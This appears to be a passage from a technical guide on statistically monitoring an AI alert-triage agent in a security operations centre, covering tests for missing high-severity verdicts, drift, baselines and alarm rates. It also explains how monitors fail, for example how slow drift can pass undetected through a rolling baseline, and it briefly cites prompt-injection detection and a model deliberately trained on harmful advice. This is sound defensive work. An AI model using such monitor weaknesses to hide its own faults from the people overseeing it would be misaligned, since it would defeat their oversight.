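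A feed failure that removes 60% of the traffic is easy to notice without statistics, but a change in the mix of alerts is harder to spot. If the agent receives 100 endpoint alerts and 400 email alerts a day, the total is still 500, but the expected number of high-severity alerts falls from 2 to 1 a day. The probability of a three-day window with no high-severity alerts then rises from 0.0025 to 0.05.

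The SOC can define the types by anything it knows about an alert before the agent receives it, including its source severity. Grouping by source severity helps because the expected count then falls in quiet periods, when the tools raise fewer severe alerts. But the groups must not depend on anything the agent produces. If a SOC grouped alerts by the agent's risk score, a faulty agent that scored everything low would also lower the expected number of high-severity verdicts, and the test would miss the fault.

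A p-value of 0.55 does not show that the agent is working. With only 0.2 expected verdicts a day, it would take 23 days without one to reach the 1% limit, so the SOC can learn almost nothing about the agent from the test while the endpoint feed is down. The agent may be doing worse than usual on the email alerts, because its searches of the endpoint logs now come back empty. Once the feed is working again, the SOC needs to run a new test on the agent.

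Drug companies have a similar problem, and they have measured how well this kind of test works. In a clinical trial, each site (a hospital or clinic) must report its patients' adverse events, meaning the medical problems they have. A site that reports too few may be overlooking them. *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?* describes a cancer trial in which central monitoring flagged a site because it had reported no adverse events across 16 patients. As in a SOC, a zero is more suspicious when more events would normally have occurred by that point.

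*An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting* (Koneswarakantha, Adyanthaya and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that takes this into account without assuming a Poisson distribution. For each site, the software picks a number of visits that most of its patients have completed and calculates the average number of adverse events per patient up to that visit. It then repeatedly replaces the site's patients with random patients from the whole study who have completed that many visits. The share of these artificial sites whose average is no higher than the real site's works as a p-value. A SOC could similarly draw 900 endpoint alerts and 600 email alerts at random from its 90 normal days, repeat this many times, and count how often a draw contains no high-severity verdict.

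Three drug companies tested the software. In Roche's most favourable simulation, each site had ten patients who made about 20 visits and had an adverse event at every second visit, so a normal site would report about 100 events. The software caught 97.6% of sites that left out half of their events, but only 27.2% of sites that left out a quarter, and it wrongly flagged 0.2% of sites that reported every event. In simulations based on Roche's actual studies, where event counts were often lower, it caught 49.3% of sites that left out half. Boehringer Ingelheim chose its alarm limit differently in a medium-sized simulated trial, where the software caught 88.9% of sites that left out a quarter but also flagged 40.5% of sites that reported every event.

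Merck used real trials in which a site had broken the rules on reporting adverse events. Across its portfolio, the software flagged only 20% of these sites. One reason is that 30% of them had reported more events than average. They had failed to report particular events, which barely affects a total. A count of high-severity verdicts has the same limitation. The SOC in the example expects only 14 of these verdicts a week, compared with 100 events at Roche's ideal site, so it should expect to notice only the loss of more than half its high-severity verdicts within a single week.

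### Comparing the whole severity mix

Instead of one class of verdict, a SOC can compare the whole distribution of severities with the baseline. The standard method is *Pearson's chi-square test*. For each class, take the difference between the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*, square it and divide by *E*. The chi-square statistic is the sum:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

Dividing by *E* puts the classes on a comparable scale, because a difference of 14 verdicts is small if the SOC expected 861 and large if it expected 14. The p-value comes from the chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of classes minus one.

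Suppose the silence in the running example lasts a full week. The agent gives 3,500 verdicts, and at the baseline rates 75% should be low, 24.6% medium and 0.4% high. Instead, none are high and there are 14 more medium verdicts than expected, as if the agent had moved every high-severity alert down one class.

| Severity | Expected | Observed | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,625 | 2,625 | 0 |
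| Medium | 861 | 875 | 0.23 |
| High | 14 | 0 | 14.00 |
| Total | 3,500 | 3,500 | 14.23 |

With two degrees of freedom, a statistic of 14.23 has a p-value of about 0.0008. The chi-square test therefore detects the change, but the zero test gives a p-value about a thousand times smaller for the same week. The main reason is that the chi-square statistic doesn't depend on the direction of the change. A week with 28 high-severity verdicts and 14 fewer medium ones than expected would also score 14.23. Under the baseline, a week with 28 or more high-severity verdicts has a probability of about 0.0006, compared with 0.0000008 for a week with none. The chi-square p-value covers both kinds of week, so it mostly reflects the chance of an excess.

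Chi-square also becomes less sensitive to the loss of one class as the number of classes grows. If the agent graded severity on a ten-step scale and the other nine grades matched the baseline as closely as before, the statistic would still be about 14.2, but with nine degrees of freedom the p-value would be 0.11, too high for a SOC to act on.

In large samples the chi-square test has the opposite problem, because it flags changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) examines how banks check whether their current customers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. In one example, the share of men in a sample of 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another classical test, gives a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly any bank would care about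 the change. With 3,500 verdicts a week, chi-square reaches the 1% limit when about 2.2% of all verdicts move from low to medium. At 10,000 alerts a day (70,000 a week), a shift of 0.5% is enough. A large SOC that relied on chi-square alone would regularly get alarms that were statistically significant but unimportant.

### Why the stability index misses the loss

Banks mostly avoid the large-sample problem by using an index with fixed limits. The *population stability index* (PSI) compares the current share *P* of each class with its baseline share *q*:

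PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P*/*q*)

The index is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the distributions move apart. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) gives its earliest known source as a 1994 work by Lewis, who also proposed the usual limits. Below 0.10, the bank doesn't need to act, between 0.10 and 0.25 it should investigate, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild its model. The index is now used well beyond banking. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, also describes a value below 0.1 as a very slight change.

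In the silent week, the high class has a share of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the index becomes infinite, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. A common fix is to replace the zero with a small floor, such as 0.0001. The high class then contributes (0.0001 − 0.004) × ln(0.0001/0.004), or 0.0144, and the medium class contributes 0.00006. The total is about 0.0145, roughly a seventh of the lowest limit, so an agent that has reported no high-severity alerts for a week counts as stable by the customary standard.

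No sensible choice of floor changes this conclusion. A floor of one in a million gives an index of 0.033, and the floor would have to be smaller than one in 10 trillion for the index to reach 0.1. Potgieter and colleagues use a version of the formula that leaves out empty classes, which gives an index of 0.00006. In that version, the disappearance of the top class affects the index only through the 14 extra medium verdicts.

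The index stays low despite the loss because it weights each class by the change in its share, and a class with a 0.4% share can lose at most 0.4 percentage points. For the index to reach 0.1 through a shift between the other two classes, about 15% of all verdicts, or 525 a week, would have to move from low to medium. That would be a large change in the agent's behaviour, but probably less dangerous than losing the 14 most serious verdicts. Weighting by share may be reasonable for a bank, since a small group of customers accounts for a small part of its loans, but in a SOC the smallest class is the most important.

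Fixed limits make this worse because they ignore the number of verdicts. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples spread over ten equally large classes. With 50 observations and no real change, the index was above 0.25 in 23.6% of samples. With 500 observations and a moderate real change, it reached 0.25 in 0.03% of them. In large samples with no real change, the index multiplied by the number of observations has approximately a chi-square distribution, which gives a better limit. With 3,500 verdicts in three classes, chance alone would push the index above roughly 0.003 in one week out of a hundred. The observed value of 0.0145 is about five times as high. Its exact p-value still depends on the arbitrary floor, so it's safer to follow du Pisanie and colleagues and simulate many weeks from the baseline proportions, calculate the index for each in the same way, and count how often it is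 at least as high as the observed value.

Potgieter and colleagues suggest replacing the index with a chi-square statistic that allows for a tolerable shift in each class. The user sets this tolerance as a multiple of the normal sampling variation, and a larger tolerance raises the alarm limit. With the settings from their banking examples, the tolerance in the silent week would be 2.6 verdicts per class, and the upper limit would be a chi-square value of about 7.4. The observed value is 14.23, so this method would raise the alarm.

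Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss two other measures, which give opposite results in the silent week. The *overlap* is the share of probability that two distributions have in common. It is easy to explain to managers, but it is still 99.6% in that week. The other measure is the largest relative change in any class, |*P* − *q*|/*q*. The high class has changed by 100%, the largest loss possible, and the medium class by only 1.6%. However, small classes vary a lot by chance. If a SOC raised the alarm whenever the high class changed by half or more in either direction, a healthy agent would trigger it about one week in 13. The zero test and the lower-tail test also focus on the high class, but they account for this variation.

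A SOC should therefore test its top severity class separately and use chi-square as a general check on the rest of the severity mix. Chi-square can detect faults that don't affect the top class, such as an agent that starts labelling low-severity alerts medium.

### Other outputs worth testing

High-severity verdicts are rare, so even if they stop entirely, their absence takes days to become statistically clear. Every investigation also produces other measurements, such as the agent's stated confidence, the length of its reasoning and the number of tools it calls. Because these are available for all 500 alerts a day, a change in them can show up much sooner. AWS recommends recording how many rounds of reasoning an agent goes through, which tools it selects, how often it escalates and how its confidence scores are distributed, and expects subtle changes to appear in these measurements first.

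Tool calls are probably the most useful of these for a triage agent, because the searches determine many of its decisions. Suppose an investigation normally averages 4 tool calls, with a standard deviation of 2. If investigations are independent, the average over a day's 500 alerts will typically vary by about 2/√500, or 0.09. A fall of 0.3, to 3.7, is more than three times that, so the SOC could detect it within a day. The share of searches that return nothing deserves its own test, since it can rise sharply while the number of calls stays the same.

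A change in the length of an agent's reasoning may indicate that someone has changed a setting. Operators often shorten or switch off a model's reasoning to save money, and Kaplan found that this can expose faults that don't appear when the model reasons fully. He trained an open model on medical advice, a growing share of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until the share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share increased. The experiment did not involve security alerts, and the training was deliberately harmful, but a sudden drop in reasoning length is at least a good reason to check the verdicts more closely.

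Confidence scores are worth testing only if they vary, which those of Canale's fine-tuned models did not. The SOC can compare the distribution of scores with the baseline using a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. The test finds the share of verdicts at or below each possible score in both samples, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. *You've Changed* (2025) applies this test to linguistic features of the text that models write. The test could reliably distinguish between models, and it also detected some subtle prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the text a model reads. A SOC could test the agent's written rationales in the same way, and might learn of a new model before the supplier announces it.

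The same test would be a poor choice for severity labels. In the silent week, the largest difference between the cumulative shares is 0.4%, while the 5% limit for 3,500 verdicts is about 2.3%.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measures into one score, including the variation in the length of an agent's responses and a chi-square statistic for how often it uses each tool. The index runs from 0 to 1, and values below 0.75 in three consecutive windows count as drift. The three measures of tool use together have a weight of 0.25. If all three fell from 1 to 0 while the other nine stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75, which does not count as drift. An agent whose tools had completely failed could therefore go undetected, at least until the failure affected its other outputs. Rath tested the index only on simulated workflows.

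Kaplan found the same problem in real measurements. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. Testing each output separately is better, with stricter limits to allow for the number of tests. Kaplan also recommends a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should show no difference. A SOC can do this by comparing normal weeks from its 90-day baseline with one another. If much more than 1% of these comparisons produce a p-value below 1%, the test's assumptions are wrong and the SOC should correct them before relying on it.

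All of these tests compare totals, so they can miss a change in which alerts the agent escalates. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes running the old and new versions of a system on the same fixed set of inputs and calculating the share for which the outcome changes:

D = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)]

Here *g*(*x*) is the outcome for input *x*, such as "escalate" or "close". If a new version closes 20 alerts that the old one escalated and escalates 20 that the old one closed, the totals stay the same, but D counts all 40 changes. A change may be an improvement, so D can only identify the alerts that someone should inspect.

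The composition of the fixed set matters as much as the formula. If a new version closed every serious alert and was otherwise unchanged, D would be 0.4% on an ordinary mix of alerts and 50% on a set where half are serious.

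## Choosing the window and the baseline

All of these tests compare a window with a baseline, and the SOC has to choose both. If the window is too short, even an agent that has stopped working won't trigger the alarm, while a wrong baseline might trigger it on an ordinary weekend.

### How long a silence must last

With a limit of α and a normal rate of λ verdicts a day, the zero test raises an alarm after ln(1/α)/λ silent days. The window must therefore contain ln(1/α) expected verdicts, whatever the normal rate. This is 4.6 for a limit of 1% and 6.9 for a limit of 0.1%, and each tenfold tightening of the limit adds 2.3. In the running example, 6.9 expected verdicts take 3.5 days, but they take about 207 days if the agent normally gives one a month. An agent that has stopped reporting would go unnoticed for that long, and in both cases it will have closed about seven serious alerts on average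 before the alarm.

Busy SOCs can use shorter windows. If 0.4% of alerts normally get a high-severity verdict, the 0.1% limit requires about 1,725 alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports roughly 100 alerts a day at the median organisation and close to 1,000 at the largest, so the window would be about 17 days for the median organisation and less than two days for the largest.

The window can also be too short. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a SOC that still has hundreds of high-priority alerts a day after filtering. If an agent there normally gave 200 high-severity verdicts a day, the formula would require a window of only 50 minutes. But in the paper's analysis of 596 alerts, most attacks were over within four hours, so a 50-minute gap may only mean that no attack is under way.

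### Partial losses and long windows

A complete stop is the easiest fault to detect. For a partial loss, the SOC needs the lower-tail test and a longer window. *Online Score Statistics for Detecting Clustered Change in Network Point Processes* (2022) recommends choosing the smallest change worth detecting, then using the shortest window with enough *power* (the probability of detecting that change). The table applies this method to the running example, with a limit of 0.1%.

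| Share of high-severity verdicts lost | Window | Expected verdicts | Alarm at or below | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 days | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Three-quarters | 11 days | 22 | 8 | 89% |
| Half | 28 days | 56 | 33 | 85% |
| A quarter | 133 days | 266 | 216 | 88% |

The last window is longer than the 90 days of history used for the baseline, so a SOC of this size can't realistically detect the loss of a quarter of its high-severity verdicts by counting them.

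Long windows are slow to detect a complete stop because they still contain days from before it. After three silent days, a 28-day window includes 25 normal days, with about 50 verdicts. The alarm triggers if the count is 33 or lower, and the probability of that is less than 1%.

Running a short and a long window together solves this. *A multiple filter test for the detection of rate changes* (2013) gives a simulated example in which the rate of events changes three times. A window of length 10 detected the first change, one of length 25 the second and one of length 150 the third, and no single window could detect all three. According to the paper, each additional window also makes a false alarm more likely, so the alarm threshold has to rise.

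Dividing the limit delays the zero test's alarm only slightly. If the SOC splits its 0.1% limit equally between two windows, the short one needs ln(2,000), or 7.6, expected verdicts instead of 6.9, which delays the alarm by about eight hours. Splitting the limit among ten windows or streams would delay it by a little over a day.

### Pooling streams and counting by alerts

A SOC can also shorten the wait by pooling streams. Suppose ten branches of a company each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy averages one high-severity verdict a month. A single copy would have to be silent for 207 days to reach the 0.1% limit, but all ten together would reach it in 21. Pooling works if the fault affects every copy, as a bad model update would. If only one copy fails, the total falls by just a tenth, which is easy to miss.

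Pooling severity classes is usually a mistake for the same reason. The agent in the example gives about 123 medium verdicts and 2 high ones a day. The combined count normally varies by about 11 a day, so nobody would notice the loss of the 2 high-severity verdicts.

If the branches differ, a statistical model can pool some of the information without treating them as identical. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* does this for sick leave at many workplaces. It estimates the trend and seasonal pattern from all sites and adjusts the result up or down for each one. A SOC could use the same kind of model for several agents, which would especially help with an agent that has little history of its own.

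Another option is to measure the window in alerts instead of days, as the binomial formula does. Some evidence for this comes from outbreak detection. In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) studied daily counts of patients with particular symptoms. When they based the expected count on the total number of visits that day, its average error fell from 4.2 to 2.4 patients at military clinics and from 2.2 to 2.0 in hospital emergency departments. They were looking for unusually high counts, but an accurate expected count is just as necessary for detecting low ones.

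A total can mislead, however, if it changes for unrelated reasons. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how England monitored local Covid-19 outbreaks with a model that initially adjusted for the number of tests. In March 2021, schoolchildren began regular testing and the number of tests rose sharply, so the share of positive results fell. When testing declined about a week later, that share rose, which caused more areas to receive a red warning. The team removed the adjustment and went back to counting cases.

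The same could happen in a SOC if a new rule added 500 harmless alerts a day to the existing 500. A window of 1,725 alerts would then last 1.7 days, in which a healthy agent would give about 3.4 high-severity verdicts instead of 6.9. The chance of a healthy agent giving none would rise from 0.1% to 3%. Calculating the expected count separately for each type of alert prevents this, because the new rule's alerts add almost nothing to the total.

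### Weekly cycles

An agent that averages 2 high-severity verdicts a day may give far more on weekdays than on weekends. Suppose it averages 2.6 on a weekday and 0.5 on a weekend day. The weekly total is still 14, but the expected count for a whole weekend is 1, and the probability of a silent weekend is e^(−1), or 37%. The flat rate of 2 a day gives an expected count of 4 and a probability of 1.8%. A SOC that used the flat rate would expect about one silent weekend a year, when the true expected number is about 19.

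The flat rate also makes the test react too slowly on weekdays. The true probability of no alerts from Wednesday to Friday is 0.04%, but the flat rate gives 0.25%, which is too high to trigger an alarm at the 0.1% limit. From Friday to Sunday, the true probability is 2.7%. A weekend adds little to the expected count, so if alerts stop at the start of Saturday, the alarm comes only about nine hours earlier than if they stop at the start of Monday.

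The benefit of a weekly adjustment depends on the data. In the study by Tokars and colleagues, the military clinics had 16% to 21% of their weekly visits on each weekday and 3% to 4% on each weekend day. Estimating weekdays and weekends separately cut the average error from 4.2 to 2.4 patients, as did adjusting for total visits. Doing both cut it to 2.2. The emergency departments were almost equally busy every day, and separate estimates made detection there slightly worse because the baseline had to reach further back to find enough weekend days. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* also found little benefit in New York City's data. A SOC should therefore check its own records for a weekly cycle before adding one to the baseline.

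### Clusters of alerts

One attack often produces several verdicts, so the counts vary more than Poisson counts would (overdispersion). The usual measure is φ, the variance divided by the mean, which is 1 for Poisson counts and higher for clustered ones.

The *negative binomial distribution* allows for this extra variation. If φ stays constant, the probability of an empty window with μ expected verdicts is

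P(0) = φ^(−μ/(φ−1))

With an average of 2 high-severity verdicts a day and a variance three times the mean, the probability of three days without any is 3^(−3), or 3.7%, about 15 times the Poisson figure. The table shows how higher values of φ affect the zero test in this example.

| Variance divided by mean (φ) | Probability of three silent days | Expected verdicts needed at the 0.1% limit | Silent days needed |
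|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 0.25% | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 8.9% | 17.2 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 22% | 27.0 | 13.5 |

The same distribution arises if verdicts arrive in independent clusters of varying size. When φ is 3, the 2 verdicts a day come in about 1.1 clusters. A window is empty only if no cluster arrives, so the zero test needs 6.9 expected clusters, however many verdicts each contains. If a SOC can reliably group verdicts that belong to the same attack, it can count the groups and use the simple Poisson formula.

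Raw alerts can be far more clustered than assumed in the table. Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, analysed 251 million alerts that 120 sensors recorded at an American university over about two months. Critical alerts averaged 5.64 a minute with a standard deviation of 14.26, so the variance was about 36 times the mean. If an agent's daily verdicts were equally clustered, three silent days would be more likely than not. They are probably less clustered, because the university's figures include repeats that a deduplication filter would drop. Gurjar and Camp also tried a more complex model, in which each alert temporarily makes further alerts more likely, but it did not work consistently across severities or timescales.

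Leslie, Harang and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions*, found that a negative binomial model also fitted confirmed intrusions at 41 organisations better than a Poisson model. This is limited support for using the model in a SOC, which needs to know how its own count varies from day to day. The study compared totals between organisations, and some organisations attract more attacks than others.

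The SOC can estimate φ from its 90 normal days, but should first remove any weekly cycle. An average of 2.6 verdicts per weekday and 0.5 per weekend day would raise φ to about 1.45 even without clustering. Attacks that last several days also make the counts on neighbouring days dependent on each other. *SherAgent* found a few attacks that lasted over a day, and extreme cases that lasted up to a month. If the SOC plans to test three-day windows, it should therefore also calculate φ from three-day totals.

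If a SOC can't estimate φ well, it can at least treat the Poisson window as a minimum. *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison* (2019) reaches this conclusion for service interruptions, where overdispersed data always require a longer wait than the Poisson formula gives.

### Baselines from too little history

So far, the baseline rate of 2 a day has been treated as exact, but the SOC only estimated it, from 180 verdicts in 90 days. A *gamma distribution* can describe how plausible each possible rate is, given that record. Averaging the Poisson probability of an empty window over all these rates gives

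P(0) = (*n*/(*n* + *T*))^*S*

where *n* is the number of days of history, *S* is the number of high-severity verdicts in them and *T* is the length of the window in days. With 90 days of history, the probability of three silent days is (90/93)^180, or 0.27%. With only 14 days and 28 verdicts, it is (14/17)^28, or 0.44%. The Poisson formula with an exact rate gives 0.25%, so even two weeks of history are nearly enough for this test.

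Rare outputs need much more history. If the agent has given only three verdicts of some kind in 90 days, the formula requires 810 silent days to reach the 0.1% limit, compared with 207 if the rate were known to be exactly one a month. Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could easily be half or a third of the estimate.

More history makes the estimate more precise only if the rate stays the same. *Measuring the rate of glitches in interferometric gravitational wave detectors* (2026) describes this problem for short bursts of noise in physics experiments. With about one burst a minute, measuring the rate to within 10% takes 100 minutes, but the rate is likely to change sooner. In general, 10% precision requires 100 independent events. For the agent in the example, this means 50 days of history, or 150 if the variance is three times the mean. Few SOCs leave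 their rules, tools and models unchanged for that long.

A short baseline is riskier when the SOC must estimate more than the average. Rakitzis, Mamzeridou and Maravelakis (2024), in *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters*, studied counts with more zeros than a Poisson model predicts. Their model has two parameters, one for the extra zeros and one for the average count the rest of the time. They simulated each baseline 50,000 times and calculated the average run length, the mean time until a false alarm.

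In one case, a monitor set up with the true parameters would raise a false alarm after 234 observations on average. When the parameters were estimated from 200 observations, the average rose to 566, with a standard deviation of 1,117. Two organisations with the same kind of process could therefore end up with very different monitors. Adjusting the alarm threshold brought the average back to 234, but the standard deviation was still 390. Rakitzis and colleagues advise against baselines of 100 or 200 observations and recommend at least 1,000, although in some cases even 5,000 were not enough. They also note that a small sample may consist entirely of zeros, which makes estimation impossible.

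These results don't apply directly to a silent agent, because the lower alarm limit is zero in every tabulated case, so the monitors can detect too many events but never too few. The warning about estimation error still applies. A thousand daily counts would take almost three years to collect, and counting by the hour wouldn't help, because dividing the same 180 verdicts into smaller slices doesn't add information about their rate. A SOC with 90 days of data is better off with a model that has only one or two parameters.

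Tokars and colleagues tested a longer baseline by inserting artificial extra patients into the records. After they adjusted for total visits, extending the baseline from 7 to 28 days raised the share of days on which they detected the extra patients from 70.8% to 79.4% at the clinics and from 53.6% to 64.8% in the emergency departments. The expected count was no more accurate, but the estimate of its normal variation became more stable. The New York researchers kept a 7-day baseline because a longer one hardly changed the average error, but that measure would not have shown this benefit.

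### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline comes from one period, such as the first 90 days, and stays the same. A rolling baseline uses the most recent days, so it adapts when the alert rate changes. This is useful if the change is legitimate, but if a fault caused it, data from the fault gradually becomes part of the baseline.

Suppose the SOC uses the last 14 days as its baseline, including the silent ones. After three silent days, the baseline has fallen from 2 alerts a day to 1.57, and the probability of the silence is 0.9% instead of the 0.25% a fixed baseline would give. The probability drops just below 0.1% on the seventh day and then rises again, because the baseline is falling faster than the silence is growing. After 14 days the baseline is zero, so the silence looks normal. With a 12-day baseline, the probability never falls below 0.25%, so an alarm with a 0.1% limit would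 never go off.

The remedy is to leave a gap between the baseline and the days under test. Tokars and colleagues left the two most recent days out of the baseline, and Simms and colleagues tested the latest 14 days against the 42 before them. *Real-time monitoring of COVID-19 dynamics using automated trend fitting and anomaly detection* also leaves the latest days out of its baseline. But a longer gap makes the baseline less current. In the English data, the typical error was 40 cases a day for predictions one day ahead and 103 for predictions 14 days ahead, when areas averaged 216 cases a day.

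A gap helps with sudden changes, but slow ones can still enter the baseline. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem in a simulation where five AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, asked one another questions and stored the answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. At each step, the monitor condensed the agents' answers into one number and raised an alarm if that number was too far from the baseline average.

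With a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the monitor raised repeated alarms although the agents were only learning new answers. With a rolling baseline of the previous 200 steps, these alarms mostly disappeared. The researchers then made one agent start giving a false answer. With the rolling baseline, the monitor clearly detected the change when it was sudden but mostly missed it when it was gradual, even though the other agents' accuracy suffered lasting damage.

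Helm and colleagues prove that all rolling baselines of the kind they study have this weakness. Once a lasting change fills the whole baseline period, the monitor is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed. Under additional assumptions, a slow enough change can avoid detection throughout. Methods that accumulate evidence over time have the same problem if their baseline also rolls.

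The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift. The proofs for rolling baselines assume that normal observations are independent and identically distributed, which the researchers acknowledge was not true even in their simulation. Their agents were also much simpler than a triage agent, and the researchers monitored the content of answers rather than a count. Still, none of these details changes the basic argument that a baseline made from recent outputs will include whatever has recently gone wrong.

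Suppose that the number of high-severity verdicts in the running example falls by 10% a month, so that it halves in under seven months. Comparing each month with the previous one would almost never raise an alarm, since even a sudden 25% drop takes more than four months to detect. Comparing with the original baseline would probably detect the halved rate within 28 days.

A SOC should use both a rolling baseline and a fixed one. The rolling baseline suits daily tests because it follows the seasons and gradual changes in the network. About once a month, someone should also compare the current rate with the fixed baseline and explain any difference. There may be a good reason for it, such as the agent having learned from the customer's notes to recognise harmless activity. If nobody can find a good reason, the SOC should treat the difference as a possible fault.

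### Faults that were there from the start

Neither type of baseline can reveal a weakness that the agent has always had. In the running example, if the network produces 4 serious alerts a day and the agent has always reported only 2 of them, the agent would still pass every test. The miss rates in the ALERT-BENCH study make this a realistic concern.

Leslie and colleagues noticed the same problem in companies that take over a new client's security. If the previous defender was less capable, the client's records may show far fewer intrusions than occurred. A SOC that replaces a weak agent with a better one could likewise see an alarming rise in high-severity verdicts only because the new agent detects more intrusions.

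A longer history from the same agent would only make its weakness look more normal. To detect that weakness, the SOC needs a reference that doesn't come from the agent.

The easiest baseline to obtain is the record of what human analysts decided before the agent arrived. Suppose they gave 270 high-severity verdicts in 90 days, and the agent gave 180 in the same length of time. If both had the same true rate and the verdicts were independent, the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of about 21, so a gap of 90 would be very unlikely. If the variance of each count were three times its mean, the standard deviation would be about 37, and the gap would be less conclusive but still worth investigating. The analysts may have been too cautious, or there may have been more attacks at the time. Reviewing a sample of the old alerts would help distinguish between these explanations.

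The severity assigned by the source tools is also independent of the agent. If analysts used to confirm 3 in 10 of the most severe source alerts and the agent confirms only 2 in 10, the SOC should find out why. However, this comparison does not cover attacks that the tools rated as minor.

The most direct reference is a parallel run, in which analysts or a second agent assess the same alerts independently. Suppose the second assessment finds 40 alerts that turn out to be serious, and the first agent reported 30 of them. The first agent's miss rate is then about 25%, provided the two don't tend to miss the same alerts. Similar agents probably do, since all five designs in the ALERT-BENCH study, which shared a model, missed some of the same attack alerts. A parallel run with human analysts or a different model is therefore more informative.

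### Cleaning and resetting the baseline

Even an accurate record may include days that should not count as normal. Suppose 40 of the 180 high-severity verdicts came from one major incident that lasted two days. Excluding those days lowers the rate from 2 a day to 1.6 and raises the Poisson probability of three days with no such verdicts from 0.25% to 0.8%. Including the incident in the baseline would therefore make an ordinary quiet period look more suspicious than it is.

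Technical faults can distort the record even more. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021) describes a database in which one week had 140,000 alerts, 20% of the total. The researchers attributed the worst anomalies to teething problems, such as long videos that repeatedly triggered the same event while someone watched them. They removed the faulty data before analysing the rest.

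A SOC can give unusual periods less weight instead of deleting them. The method that Simms and colleagues adapted does this automatically for past outbreaks. If a count differs from its expected value by more than 2.58 standard deviations, the method divides its weight by the square of that distance, so a count five standard deviations away has 1/25 of the normal weight.

Automatic cleaning can remove too much, though. Attack campaigns cause verdicts to cluster, so removing every campaign makes the counts look more regular than they are. The SOC would then underestimate φ and get false alarms from the zero test. It is safer to remove a surge when calculating the average rate but keep smaller clusters when estimating the variation. Quiet periods should stay in the baseline unless there is evidence of a fault, such as missing logs, because the zero test depends on knowing how often they occur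 normally.

A new model, prompt or severity scale may make the whole baseline obsolete. However, resetting it and collecting new data can hide a fault that the change introduced. If a new prompt makes the agent miss half of the alerts it used to report, two weeks of new data will produce a baseline of 1 a day instead of 2, and the SOC will have accepted the fault as normal.

The SOC should therefore compare the new version with the old baseline before discarding that baseline, because without it the SOC could not calculate how unlikely a silence is. It can allow for legitimate change by giving the old record less weight, for example by treating the 90 days as if they were only 10 days with 20 verdicts. If the new version is then silent for its first three days, the gamma formula gives a probability of (10/13)^20, or 0.5%. This is twice the original figure but still low enough to justify an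 investigation.

Ideally, the SOC also runs the old and new versions side by side on live alerts before switching, much as *RADE* proposes for a fixed set of inputs. Simms and colleagues tested every change to their monitoring system in parallel with the live version, even during the pandemic.

If someone edits a single detection rule, the SOC only needs to re-estimate the alerts from that rule and can keep the rest of the baseline. This is another reason to calculate expected counts by type of alert. It also helps to store the version of the model, prompt and rules with every verdict. An agent that gets a new model every month never accumulates 90 comparable days, and without version records the SOC might average several different agents into one baseline.

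## Watching the stream continuously

The tests so far give the error rate for a single check of one window, but monitoring software checks the stream continually. Suppose it runs the zero test every hour and raises the alarm whenever the last 2.3 days contain no high-severity verdict, which corresponds to a limit of 1% in the running example. Each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, but there are 24 checks a day, each covering a slightly different window. A healthy agent will trigger this alarm about once every 50 days, and has an over 80% chance of triggering it at least once in 90 days.

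If the software checks continuously, even a healthy agent will eventually go long enough without a high-severity alert to cross any fixed limit, so a stricter limit only postpones the false alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes a way to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, but its detection delay typically grows with the time the monitor has already been running. A failure after three years would typically go unnoticed for longer than one in the first month. Most monitors are therefore designed to allow occasional false alarms but limit how often they occur.

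### Average run length and detection delay

For such monitors, the average run length (the mean time to a false alarm) replaces the p-value, and the detection delay replaces power. An average run length of 500 days means roughly a 1-in-500 chance of a false alarm each day. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the same conversion for a language model's tokens (words or parts of words), where an average run length of 100 tokens corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per token.

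The delay depends on what happened just before the change. If the agent gave a high-severity verdict a minute before it failed, the monitor has no evidence yet, whereas after a quiet day it already has some. Lorden (1971) therefore proposed measuring the mean delay after the least favourable history. Unless stated otherwise, the delays below are measured this way.

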